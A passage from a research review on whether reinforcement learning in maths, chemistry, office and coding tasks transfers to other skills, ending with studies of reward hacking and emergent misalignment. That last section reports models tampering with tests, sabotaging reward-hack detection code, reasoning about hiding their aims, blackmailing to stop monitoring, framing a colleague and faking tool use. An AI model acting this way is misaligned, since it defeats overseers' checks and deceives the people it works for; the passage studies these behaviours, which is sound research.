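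The copy trained on short solutions is stronger evidence because it had the highest planning score of all, even though it had barely improved on AIME 2024 and hadn't learned to reason at length. Better mathematical reasoning can't explain that score. All three copies had learned to finish a problem with a clear answer, which may account for most of the increase in planning scores.

Format can have effects this large. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller model from the same family, Qwen3-8B-Base, on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. The model often wrote the symbols for a line break as text instead of starting a new line, so its programs wouldn't run. Correcting this automatically raised its score from 9.8% to 43.1% without any training.

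The trained copies choose the right answer about two times in three, so they have some skill at these questions. But we can't tell from the scores how much of that skill the model had before the training. Huan and colleagues also used only the multiple-choice part of ACPBench, in which a model has to recognise a right answer but doesn't have to make a plan and carry it out.

### A survey with less encouraging results

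*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2025) compared 18 publicly available models before and after reinforcement learning, using 16 tests of mathematics, programming and "knowledge-intensive reasoning" (law, finance, medicine and checking claims against tables). On average, the models gained 2.87 points in the areas they were trained on and lost 3.19 points elsewhere.

Results varied greatly between the models behind these averages. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the areas they were trained on. Outside those areas, the changes ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24. Without the three models that lost more than 23 points each, the average change outside the training areas would be a gain of 1.3 points, though nine of the remaining 15 models still got worse there. The developers also used different data, methods and settings, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the training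 subject.

For this reason, Hu and colleagues trained three models themselves, all starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. They used GRPO to train each model on 40,000 problems. One model trained on mathematics, one on code, and one on other subjects that need knowledge. The maths model improved at both mathematics and programming. The code model's gains carried over to mathematics less reliably than the maths model's gains carried over to code. Both models got worse on the knowledge tests.

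The third model improved at mathematics, stayed about the same at programming and, oddly, got worse on the knowledge tests, the area closest to its training. Hu and colleagues conclude that mathematics and code share a structured way of reasoning, while law, finance and medicine have too little in common with it, or with one another, for practice in one field to help much in another. Another possible reason is that knowledge tests depend on facts, and practice at reasoning won't teach a model with 1.5 billion weights a fact about a drug that it doesn't already have.

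During the maths training, the gap between gains in mathematics and gains in other skills widened at first and then levelled off, so longer training on the same problems didn't close it.

### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious difference is size, since one study trained a model with 14 billion weights and the other trained models with 1.5 billion. Other results give little support to the idea that larger models learn more general lessons from the same problems. Hu and colleagues compared larger and smaller models within the same families and found that gains grew faster with size in the training areas than elsewhere. The wider set of models that Huan and colleagues examined has no clear trend with size. In one family trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, the index for other reasoning was 94% at 1.5 billion weights, 10% at 7 billion and 60% at 14 billion.

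The starting model probably matters more. Qwen3-14B-Base had only been pretrained, so reinforcement learning could teach it to answer questions properly, reason before answering and stop when finished, all of which help on nearly any test. Hu and colleagues mostly started with models that could already follow instructions, and the one they used for their own experiments had also learned to reason at length, so the easy improvements had already been made.

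A few exceptions in their survey fit this explanation. Three of the 18 models began from plain versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, without the extra training that turns such a model into an assistant. Two of them gained 30 and 25 points at code, far more than any other model gained in its own area. But outside code, one lost 23 points and the other gained 24, so a plain starting model allows large changes but does not make them reliable.

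The choice of tests explains some of the remaining difference. Mathematics helps with programming and with the physics questions in GPQA, and Huan and colleagues found substantial transfer on these tests. The gain on their one medical test was small, fairly close to what Hu and colleagues found. The two groups also combine results differently. Huan and colleagues use relative gains, which give more weight to tests with low starting scores, whereas Hu and colleagues measure changes in points and give more weight to tests with more questions.

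Neither study's results fully support its strongest claim. Hu and colleagues argue that weak transfer is inherent to this kind of training, whatever the starting model. But when they repeated the maths training with Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and a statistically significant 1.4 points outside it, whereas the original model had lost 1.8 points outside mathematics. Together, the results best support the more modest claim that maths practice often helps with programming and sometimes with science, but does little for subjects that depend on specialised knowledge.

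### Practice at conversation also improves maths

When a model gets better at programming after maths training, the cause could be the maths problems or the source of the reward. Yin and colleagues tested this by varying the two separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 prompts. Some prompts were competition maths problems, and others were ordinary requests, such as help with a school science project or finding a place to stay in Hong Kong. For some copies, a program checked the final answer. For others, a model trained on human preferences scored the whole response without being given a correct answer.

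| Training | MATH500 | AIME, average of 2024–2026 | GPQA | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 43.4 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths problems, checked answers | 79.8 | 14.3 | 43.4 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Maths problems, preference grader | 78.8 | 12.5 | 49.0 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Ordinary requests, preference grader | 79.2 | 11.7 | 49.0 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

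The copy trained on ordinary requests did about as well at mathematics and programming as the copy trained on maths problems with checked answers, even though only 4.4% of the ordinary requests concerned mathematics or statistics. Maths practice gave a small advantage on the hardest competition problems. Both the prompts and the grader made a large difference to performance in conversation.

Much of the apparent transfer from mathematics to code may therefore be a general benefit of any sensible reinforcement learning on a pretrained model. This benefit also comes quickly. A copy trained on only 1,000 ordinary requests reached 76.4% on MATH500 and 83.5% on HumanEval, which is most of the gain in mathematics and all of the gain in programming.

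Yin and colleagues argue that the models' reasoning did improve. After maths training with checked answers, the share of MATH500 answers with sound reasoning but a faulty format fell from 1.8% to 0.6%, while the share with reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6%. But their count of reasoning errors includes responses that endlessly repeat the same words or only restate the problem. A model that learns to avoid such responses will score better even if it learns no mathematics.

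The effect of format is easier to see in programming. The HumanEval score fell from 58.5% to 7.3% after one pass through the maths problems, then rose to 81.1% after five. The model's programming skill is unlikely to have vanished and returned that fast. Yin and colleagues say the early scores mostly reflect how quickly each copy learned the response format.

After the same training on maths problems with checked answers, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 3.2 points on MATH500 and 1.8 on HumanEval, compared with 8.2 and 24.4 for the Qwen model. The Llama model could already follow instructions before this training, so the result fits the idea that a plain pretrained model has more easy gains to make, although the two models also differ in size, family and pretraining.

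Yin and colleagues' results for science don't match those of Huan and colleagues. Maths training with checked answers didn't change the GPQA score at all. GPQA has only 198 questions, and two runs of another set-up in the study differed by 4 points on it, so a modest gain could have gone unnoticed, but not a gain of 15 points. One plausible reason for the mismatch is that Yin and colleagues limited responses to 3,072 tokens in training, while Huan and colleagues allowed about 16,000. Their larger model may have learned to reason for longer, which would help with difficult science questions.

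### A model trained only on chemistry

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, took the narrow approach much further with a model called ether0. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025, *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*) made it by training Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, a general assistant with 24 billion weights, on about 640,000 chemistry problems whose answers were molecules or reactions. For example, the model had to propose a molecule with a given number of atoms of each element, change a molecule to make it dissolve more easily, or find purchasable ingredients for making one.

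The training had four stages. The model first learned to imitate about 14,000 examples of reasoning, which DeepSeek-R1 had written and another model had shortened. The researchers then trained seven specialists by GRPO, each on one task or a group of related tasks. Next, they trained a single model to imitate the specialists' correct answers. Finally, they used GRPO again to train that model on all the tasks.

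ether0 became very good at these tasks. It beat the general models in the comparison, including OpenAI's o1, on every type of problem that required it to produce a molecule or reaction rather than choose from a list. It also predicted the products of reactions with 70% accuracy after 46,000 training examples, while an older specialised program, trained on nearly 480,000 reactions, reached 64.1%.

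Outside these tasks, the evidence is that models lose skills. ether0 could no longer follow general instructions or hold a conversation, although the model it started from could do both. Narayanan, Braza and colleagues (2025) also report that ether0 does poorly on ChemBench, a standard chemistry test, and struggles to recall the common names of compounds, even though it is better than human experts at designing molecules.

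Narayanan and colleagues reported no tests of ether0 in mathematics, programming, planning or other sciences, so we don't know whether any skill improved outside chemistry. They also reported nothing on whether it pursued goals or could detect when it was being tested. They counted how often it checked an answer, backtracked or set subgoals. These behaviours became more common on some tasks, including the one about numbers of atoms, and changed little on others, such as completing part of a molecule. Because they depended so much on the task, even within chemistry, they are weak evidence of a general tendency to plan.

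Narayanan and colleagues attribute the lost abilities to the intensive reinforcement learning. But ether0 also went through two stages of imitation training, and every training problem called for a molecule, a reaction or a choice from a list. The results therefore show that a developer can make an excellent scientific tool without preserving the model's other skills, but not that reinforcement learning on science necessarily erases them.

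### New abilities or old ones made more likely

The leading explanation of transfer is that reinforcement learning changes a model little and mainly makes it more likely to use abilities it already had. The model would more often use skills from pretraining that help with mathematics, such as breaking a problem into parts, and these would also help with other tasks. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, pushes the model towards another system's way of writing, which may interfere with unrelated abilities.

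Huan and colleagues support this by measuring how far their models had moved from the original. KL divergence measures how differently two models assign probabilities to the next token, and is zero if they always agree. On maths problems, the divergence from the original was 0.084 for the copy with reinforcement learning and 0.372 for the copy trained on short solutions. On instruction-following requests, it was 0.019 and 0.283 respectively. On one maths puzzle, the copy with reinforcement learning chose a token that the original would have ranked differently in only 15 places, compared with 390 for an SFT copy.

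They also compared the models' internal activity before and after training, reducing it to two dimensions. On maths problems, the average shift was 8.5 with reinforcement learning and 19.2 with SFT on long reasoning. On the everyday tests, the shifts were nearly the same, 36.9 and 38.2, even though the average score was 53.2% with reinforcement learning and 21.1% with SFT. So the size of the internal change, measured this way, doesn't explain why one copy kept its everyday skills and the other lost them. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, was 50 times higher for SFT, which further weakens the comparison.

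A later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2026) instead attributes transfer to "on-policy" training, in which a model learns from its own responses. It reports that this works with either rewards or supervised learning. That makes sense if the aim is to preserve existing skills, since the model was already likely to write the responses it learns from.

In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues made the best-known case that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve but doesn't enable it to solve new ones. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up or overtook them when given enough attempts.

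Yin and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 90 AIME problems. With one attempt, the original model solved 7.7% and the copy trained on maths with checked answers solved 14.3%. With 32 attempts, the original solved 30 of the 90 and the trained copy 35. Most of the difference in single attempts therefore seems to come from reliability. On the 2026 exam alone, the original solved more problems with 32 attempts, 11 of 30 compared with the trained copy's 9. These differences are too small to show whether the limit exists, and the original might have caught up overall with more attempts.

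In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) studied attention heads, the network components that pass information between different parts of a text. During supervised fine-tuning, new heads kept becoming active. During reinforcement learning with GRPO, relatively few became active at a time, and many dropped out again as the reward rose and fell. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning mostly makes better use of existing knowledge. When they increased the strength of some of these heads in the original model by 30%, its score on a maths test rose from 56% to 60%. But halving the heads' strength raised the score to 63%, so this experiment gives the explanation little support.

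The best evidence on the other side comes from chemistry. In an early experiment, Narayanan and colleagues trained a model to work out how to make a given molecule, without first showing it any examples. According to the FutureHouse account, accuracy on one task stayed at 0% for about 100 training steps, until the model happened to get some answers right and began to improve. They add that some of their tasks did not occur in pretraining.

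The model produced those first correct answers before any reward had shaped it, so it must already have had some small chance of producing them. A defender of the leading explanation can point this out, but it makes the explanation nearly empty, because GRPO can only reinforce responses that a model actually writes, and so the same is true of every ability it teaches. It is more useful to ask how rare the correct responses were before training. Reinforcement learning seems able to make a model do every time what it used to do once in ten attempts, and also to build a skill out of a few lucky guesses, which is quite different.

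### Why better scores are not evidence of goals

In all of these tests, the researchers set the task and the model only has to give an answer. A higher score shows greater ability, or sometimes a better answer format, but it is not evidence that the model is inclined to pursue goals. Even a perfect score on ACPBench would show only that a model can answer questions about plans.

IFEval comes closest to measuring propensity, since following an instruction depends on what a model tends to do as well as on what it can do. The copy that Huan and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning followed instructions about as often as before. ether0, which had learned to answer with molecules, largely stopped following general instructions, but nothing suggests that it was pursuing some other aim.

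If the leading explanation of transfer is right, maths training is less likely to create goals that were absent from pretraining. It could still strengthen habits learned from human text, such as hiding mistakes or working around obstacles, if they helped to produce correct answers. A model has almost no opportunity to show such habits in a test with one question and one answer. Yin and colleagues tested only single responses or short exchanges, and ether0's training did not include tool use, so neither study shows whether a model persists through a long task in which it has to choose its own next step.

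## Training on long multi-step tasks: which habits of work carry over

A model that repairs a program may have to open files, run commands, read error messages and change its plan dozens of times before it finishes. Long tasks like this show whether a model checks its work without being told to, and whether it still does so on kinds of work it wasn't trained on. Single-answer tests mostly miss habits like these.

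### One score for forty actions

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the usual set-up in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* At each step, the model has the instructions and a record of everything it has done and seen so far. It writes some reasoning and chooses an action, and the environment returns a result. The environment gives a reward between 0 and 1 only when the task ends or the model runs out of turns. GRPO works as it does for single answers, so every action in an attempt gets the same advantage.

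Training on long tasks gives very coarse feedback, but a habit like rereading the instructions can help a model succeed on hundreds of different tasks. This gives some reason to expect that training on long, varied tasks strengthens general habits.

The main practical obstacle is that success is rare. If a model completes a task one time in ten, 43% of groups of eight attempts will produce no update, because all eight fail or, very rarely, all succeed. At one time in twenty, the figure is 66%. Developers get around this by first having the model imitate successful attempts or by giving partial credit, but partial credit can backfire. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) first tried rewarding opening portions of an attempt separately, but gave this up because their model learned to do well on those portions instead of finishing the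 task.

### Software repair without the steps

Training on realistic work doesn't always involve many steps. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct only to fix reported bugs in public software. For each bug, the model received the report and the full text of the relevant files, then proposed an edit in a single response, without ever running the program. The reward was −1 if the response was wrongly formatted, and otherwise a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the edit matched the one the human developers had accepted.

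After training on software tasks, the model's score on a standard maths test rose from 63.2% to 73.7%, and its score at predicting the output of short programs rose from 61.9% to 75.5%. Its general knowledge hardly changed. Wei and colleagues interpret these results as general reasoning learned from software alone, but much of the maths gain came from how the model formatted its answers. When they also accepted answers in a second common format, the original model scored 70.9%, reducing the gain to 2.8 points.

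The format of the model's edits affected even its bug-fixing score. Given the right files, the model fixed 5.4% of bugs before training and 34.8% after, but the share of its edits with a valid format also rose, from 12.2% to 95.6%. Among the valid edits, the original model fixed about 44% of the bugs and the trained model about 36%. The original may have managed the format mainly on easier bugs, so this doesn't show that training made the model worse at repair. Still, we can safely attribute little of the overall gain to better reasoning. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that their method prevents the model from learning through interaction, so the study provides no evidence about persistence.

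### From office work to software

The August 2026 study by Mehta and colleagues is a better test. They work at Surge AI, a company that sells training tasks of the kind they studied. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion weights, on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, slides, calendars, web searches and similar work. None was a software engineering task, although some involved terminal commands, which programmers also use. A successful attempt usually took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. A program then inspected the final files and counted how many of the task's criteria the model had met.

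The training had two stages. The model first learned to imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another company's model, Kimi K2.6. It then went through reinforcement learning on the same 363 tasks, making eight attempts at each and receiving a reward based on the share of criteria it met. The table shows the percentage of tasks the model completed before and after both stages.

| Test | Kind of work | Before | After |
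|---|---|---|---|
| 40 office tasks kept out of training | Same as training | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks with many tools | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| τ²-Bench | Serving a customer with the help of tools | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling software functions correctly | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Resolving issues in real software | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Difficult command-line work | 44.9 | 47.7 |

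After training, the model solved some SWE-Bench Pro tasks it had previously failed, but it also failed some it had previously solved. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same training run, reports that the trained model solved 77 tasks the original had failed. The net gain on the 731 tasks was only about 42, so the trained model must also have failed about 35 that the original had solved. That split would be very unlikely if the two versions were equally good. However, the researchers looked for changes in behaviour only among the tasks the model gained, and the losses might have revealed bad habits as well.

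### Four habits

Both papers compare how the original and trained models attempted the same tasks. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, looked for the point where each failed attempt went wrong, and the researchers checked its reports against the records. The papers sort the differences into four habits.

The first habit is forming the right local goal, meaning the next thing to aim for given the whole task. When asked how often homepage clicks led to store visits, the original model divided clicks by visits, got rates above 100%, wrote that this was strange, and continued. The trained model divided visits by clicks. The second habit is building working state, which means collecting and keeping the facts the task needs. The original model discarded spreadsheet cells that contained formulas, even though its report depended on their values. The trained model reopened the file to read those values.

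The third habit, keeping the parent goal, means keeping track of the larger task while fixing a local problem. In one task, the model had to plan a student's courses, all at second-year level. The original model wrote this rule down and correctly excluded STAT1010, a first-year statistics course. Later, while rearranging a semester that had too many courses, it chose STAT1010 as an elective and then declared that every course satisfied the rule. The trained model faced the same overload, but it chose a second-year English course and moved another course to a different semester.

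The researchers found a similar contrast between the two models on a software task. The original model wrote a program that preserved certain characters, as the task specified, but then changed it to pass an old test that required the program to remove them. The trained model identified the test as out of date.

The fourth habit is using external evidence, rather than one's own output, to check that work is complete. The original model extracted 44 books from a library catalogue, reread its own file and marked the job complete. The trained model compared two views of the catalogue and confirmed that both had the same 347 authors before continuing.

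These examples don't show how common the habits are, because the researchers chose them for clarity from tasks the trained model had newly solved. Counts from all 731 pairs of attempts on SWE-Bench Pro are better evidence. The share of attempts in which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. The share of retrieved information that the model had already seen in the same attempt fell from 22.5% to 14.3%, and the average number of lines it added fell from 416 to 112. Ritchie and colleagues found no good way to count how often a model keeps its parent goal, so the evidence for that habit comes only from examples.

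### What the office study leaves open

The doubling in testing is a change in propensity, but reinforcement learning may not have caused it. The model first learned to imitate attempts written by Kimi K2.6, and it could have copied Kimi's habit of checking. Mehta and colleagues did not evaluate the model between the imitation and reinforcement learning stages, and they say they can't attribute the transfer to either one from this experiment.

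The reward also paid directly for effort. When an attempt met fewer than half of its criteria, the model received either the share it had met or the following minimum, whichever was higher:

minimum = 0.05 × (number of tool calls, up to 6) + 0.05 if the attempt ended normally + 0.05 if it used several different tools

An attempt that met no criteria could therefore earn 0.40, as much as one that met four out of ten. This minimum could make a model start more tasks, use more tools and finish properly without making it better at the tasks themselves. In an earlier set of runs, the largest gain on Toolathlon came in a category where the original model had scored zero, which is where a greater willingness to try would help most. But the minimum can't have rewarded the trained model for dividing visits by clicks or for recognising an outdated test.

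All the results come from a single training run, so we don't know how much they would vary between runs. A second and third pass through the same tasks made the model worse, which suggests that it had begun to learn those particular tasks rather than general habits of work.

### Reinforcement learning alone, on coding tasks

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, October 2026), a second study from the same company, omits the imitation stage. It started with Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with about a trillion weights that was already specialised for programming, and gave it one pass of reinforcement learning on 1,700 coding tasks. In 1,000 of these, the model had to change existing software, and in the other 700 it had to produce something in a command-line environment.

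Each software task came with two sets of tests. One set checks whether the program now does what the task requested, and the model never sees these tests. The other checks that everything that worked before still works. The reward combines them:

reward = requested checks passed ÷ all requested checks, if every existing test still passes

reward = 0, if any existing test fails

An attempt that passes 3 of 12 requested checks scores 0.25, but one that passes all 12 and breaks one of 100 existing tests scores 0. So the model gains nothing by adding a feature if doing so breaks an existing one. The command-line tasks have no existing tests, so their reward is the share of checks passed.

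The trained model improved on all six outside tests. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions were equally good.

| Test | Solved before | Solved after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 439 of 731 | 474 of 731 | 0.059 |
| DeepSWE | 35 of 113 | 49 of 113 | 0.055 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 60 of 89 | 73 of 89 | 0.028 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1 of 74 | 8 of 66 | 0.010 |
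| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0 of 66 | 5 of 66 | 0.029 |
| SWE-Marathon | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0.089 |

SWE-Marathon is the most interesting test here because its tasks are far longer than anything in the training. They require building complete systems, allow a model up to ten hours, and might take a human expert up to 400 hours. But a rise from one task to five is weak evidence by itself, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 42. The combined results are more convincing. Mehta and colleagues estimate an average gain of 7 points, with an interval from 3 to 11, after counting the two overlapping versions of Terminal-Bench only once. This interval accounts for chance in the tests but not in training, since they again trained the model only once.

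The original model's failures help explain what it learned from training. In its typical failed attempt on DeepSWE, it passed 86% of the requested checks. In one case, it built nearly all of a feature with 20 listed requirements but failed 16 of 137 checks because it put two functions in the wrong place. The trained model put them where the instructions said. It also made more effort to find independent evidence. When it had to write a decompression program and had no compressed files to test the program on, it wrote a compressor first. Even so, its median attempt on DeepSWE took 98 steps, down from 150 for the original model.

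This fits the view that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably. The original model seems to have been able to do most of the work but often stopped before finishing. The new habits also follow closely from the reward, since each missed requirement lowered the score and one broken feature reduced it to zero.

Neither study shows that reinforcement learning alone on one subject produces habits that carry over to an unrelated one. The office study tests transfer to a different kind of work, but it mixes reinforcement learning with imitation. The coding study uses only reinforcement learning, but both its training and its tests are about coding and command-line work.

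### Cases where the training did not transfer

Studies with smaller models come closer to testing that, and their results are much less encouraging. Xi and colleagues used GRPO to train models with 3 and 7 billion weights in one of five simulated environments: an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a household, and a simple grid world called BabyAI. They then tested each model in the other four. On average, the 7-billion-weight models gained 41 points in the environment they trained in and 3.4 points in the others.

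Some skills transferred between similar environments. Practice with the search engine raised success in the shop from 28.6% to 47.1%, because the model learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request. But training in BabyAI lowered success in the shop to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the model came to depend on the list. The habit of building working state did not carry over well to the shop. Losing track of what they had seen or done accounted for 21.9% of errors there by models trained elsewhere, compared with 4.3% for models trained in the shop.

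Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that training a model of 8 billion weights on some tasks made it worse at others, in experiments they repeated three times. After practice in the shop, its success at household tasks fell from 25.8% to 10.8%. Training in a simulated science laboratory, where the model had to carry out experiments with tools and materials, raised its success there by 20 points but lowered it by about 2 points in each of the other three environments. This was the smallest loss caused by training in any of the four, but it was still a loss rather than a general gain in agency. Adding irrelevant details to what the model saw in training reduced the losses in most cases, perhaps because the model then had to learn to pick out what matters.

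Size may explain part of the difference from the Surge AI results. The variety of the training probably matters too, since the office tasks covered 27 kinds of work and each of these smaller models practised in a single environment. Evidence from larger models is mixed. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on 4,417 artificial tasks in 1,827 environments improved results on three outside tests of tool use, while training limited to code and search did not. By contrast, *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), about a model with 309 billion weights, reports that training on about 120,000 coding environments also helped with other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. In a smaller experiment, *Connect the Dots* (2026) reports preliminary gains in a simulated computer terminal after training on sequences of a small grid game. Narrow training can therefore have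 broader effects, but developers can't count on them, and a varied set of tasks seems more dependable.

### Assigned goals and a model's own goals

Ritchie and colleagues call the four habits together "goal-directed execution". They define this as taking the top goal from the task prompt and forming every lower goal from that one and from what the model has learned during the task. The course planner and the coding model both persisted towards a goal they had been assigned. The planner kept to second-year courses because the user had asked for them, and the coding model wrote a compressor because it needed one to test the program it had been told to write.

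A model with a goal of its own might pursue it across unrelated tasks, work towards it without being asked, or give up some success at its assigned task for it. None of these studies looked for such behaviour, so they are not evidence that the training failed to produce it. But better scores and more frequent testing don't suggest such a goal either, because a model with no aims beyond the current task would show both.

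It is also unclear whether the model aims to do what the user wants or to satisfy whatever is checking its work. In the coding study, the hidden tests checked what the instructions requested, so both aims would produce nearly the same behaviour. The abandoned version of the office training is a warning, because its score did not match the task and the model's behaviour followed the score. Distinguishing the two aims requires tasks in which following the instructions and satisfying the grader call for different behaviour.

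Persistence at an assigned goal can by itself give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, but an assignment can include limits as well as targets. In one coding task, the model had to stop the contents of web pages from jumping around as they loaded, without removing anything visible. The original model stopped the jumping partly by deleting two components, which the trained model kept. The trained model's reward during training had fallen to zero whenever it broke something that used to work. These studies don't show whether the same care extends to limits that no test enforced in training.

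## Training that rewards cheating or good conduct: effects outside the training tasks

Other researchers study how far trained conduct spreads by deliberately rewarding one kind of conduct, good or bad, in a limited setting and then testing the model on unrelated subjects. If the model also starts deceiving users or undermining the people who oversee it, the training has changed something more general than the conduct it rewarded.

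In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow kind of bad conduct produces much worse conduct in other settings. However, they used supervised fine-tuning, which gives a model full responses to imitate, and these carry far more information about how to behave than the score it gets in reinforcement learning.

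### Anthropic's model that learned to cheat

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic first gave a pretrained model information about some ways to cheat on coding tests, such as making the program quit with a success signal before any test has run. In one version of the experiment, they trained the model on invented documents that described the cheats, and in another they described them in the prompt. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's real training runs, choosing ones where the cheats worked.

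The model began to misbehave elsewhere at about the same point in training that it learned to cheat. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. In about half of its responses to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims. Further safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

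Adding a line to the training prompt that called reward hacking acceptable reduced misbehaviour outside the training tasks by 75–90%, though the model still cheated in nearly every attempt at the tasks themselves. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. Training with and without this line rewarded the same kind of cheating, so the cheating alone can't explain the wider misbehaviour. It seems to matter whether the model was cheating against its developers' wishes.

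The experiment shows what can happen when a model learns to cheat, but not how often ordinary training produces the same result. The researchers gave the model knowledge of the cheats and chose environments with known faults.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The prompt described the cheats. The model learned to cheat after a single pass through the problems, with 24 updates. They then measured misbehaviour in three ways. An automated auditor tried to draw out bad conduct in long conversations. In one invented scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, and in another it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules, which would lead to the model's own expansion.

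Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. Models trained with permission to cheat scored about the same on misbehaviour as models that hadn't cheated.

Jose and Stastny also tried giving this permission before the reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after learning to cheat, it misbehaved more than models trained without the documents. Its average score over ten measures of misbehaviour ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. The documents had already raised misbehaviour somewhat in the monitoring scenario, but the large rise came when the model learned to cheat. So what a model says about cheating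 is a poor guide to what it will learn from being rewarded for it.

### Cheating that stayed close to its training

Other experiments found much less spread beyond the training tasks. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained the open models Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on varied coding environments with exploitable faults. They didn't tell the models about any cheats, but both models found many. GPT-OSS-120B often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before cheating. In one case it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

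The models also cheated more in new environments, including a chess task and a task where faster calculation earned a higher score. However, they often gave up after trying one trick. On MacDiarmid and colleagues' six tests of misbehaviour, scores stayed near zero, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed the monitoring scenario both before and after training. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a set of tricks and some inclination to use them, but did not become generally malicious or single-minded about reward.

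They then tried to make the effect worse by telling the model during training that reward hacking was evil and it must never do it. Cheating dropped briefly and then returned, but the model behaved no worse outside the training tasks. The same two models aren't immune to broad misalignment, because both developed it when the researchers fine-tuned them on examples of bad conduct.

A replication by the UK's AI Security Institute had intermediate results. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, it produced consistent cheating but inconsistent misalignment, with average rates of about 4–12% in the best cases. Jose and Stastny report that inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit in the replication.

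An appendix to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model in the o3-mini family that learned to tamper with tests because its grader didn't detect this. By the end of training, it cheated in about 80% of attempts. It scored 0% on the paper's main test for malicious conduct. But compared with a copy trained on similar tasks with a stricter grader, it more often pretended to have used tools it didn't have and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of its objective. OpenAI also found no emergent misalignment in one training run of its larger model o3.

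The difference may arise because Anthropic's model and Jose and Stastny's had read descriptions of the cheats, while the OpenAI models and Yudelson and Ivanov's had to find them. A description may lead the model to group the cheats together as "reward hacking", which it has learned to associate with bad characters. But GPT-OSS-120B called its own conduct cheating and still didn't become malicious, so labels can't be the whole explanation.

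### Graders that reward wrong answers

In a more direct experiment, Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini on requests for code or for advice about health, law or car maintenance. One grader rewarded inaccurate or insecure responses, and another rewarded accurate ones. They then asked the model 44 unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and counted responses that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

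Models rewarded for bad answers became increasingly misaligned, especially when they started from a version of o3-mini without safety training. They also became less coherent later in training, so Wang and colleagues reported results from the last checkpoint at which less than 5% of responses were incoherent. Some models referred to another character in their reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona". Because the grader had supplied only scores and no text to imitate, the researchers infer that the training drew on a pattern the model already contained.

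They looked for such a pattern in copies of GPT-4o that they had trained by imitation to give bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. By comparing activity before and after training, they narrowed 2.1 million features to the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective one responds to speech by morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and reducing it made the misaligned copies behave better.

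Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned responses in up to 62% of cases. They searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and found stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, identified other features, tied to answering questions and giving advice, that seem to protect against misalignment.

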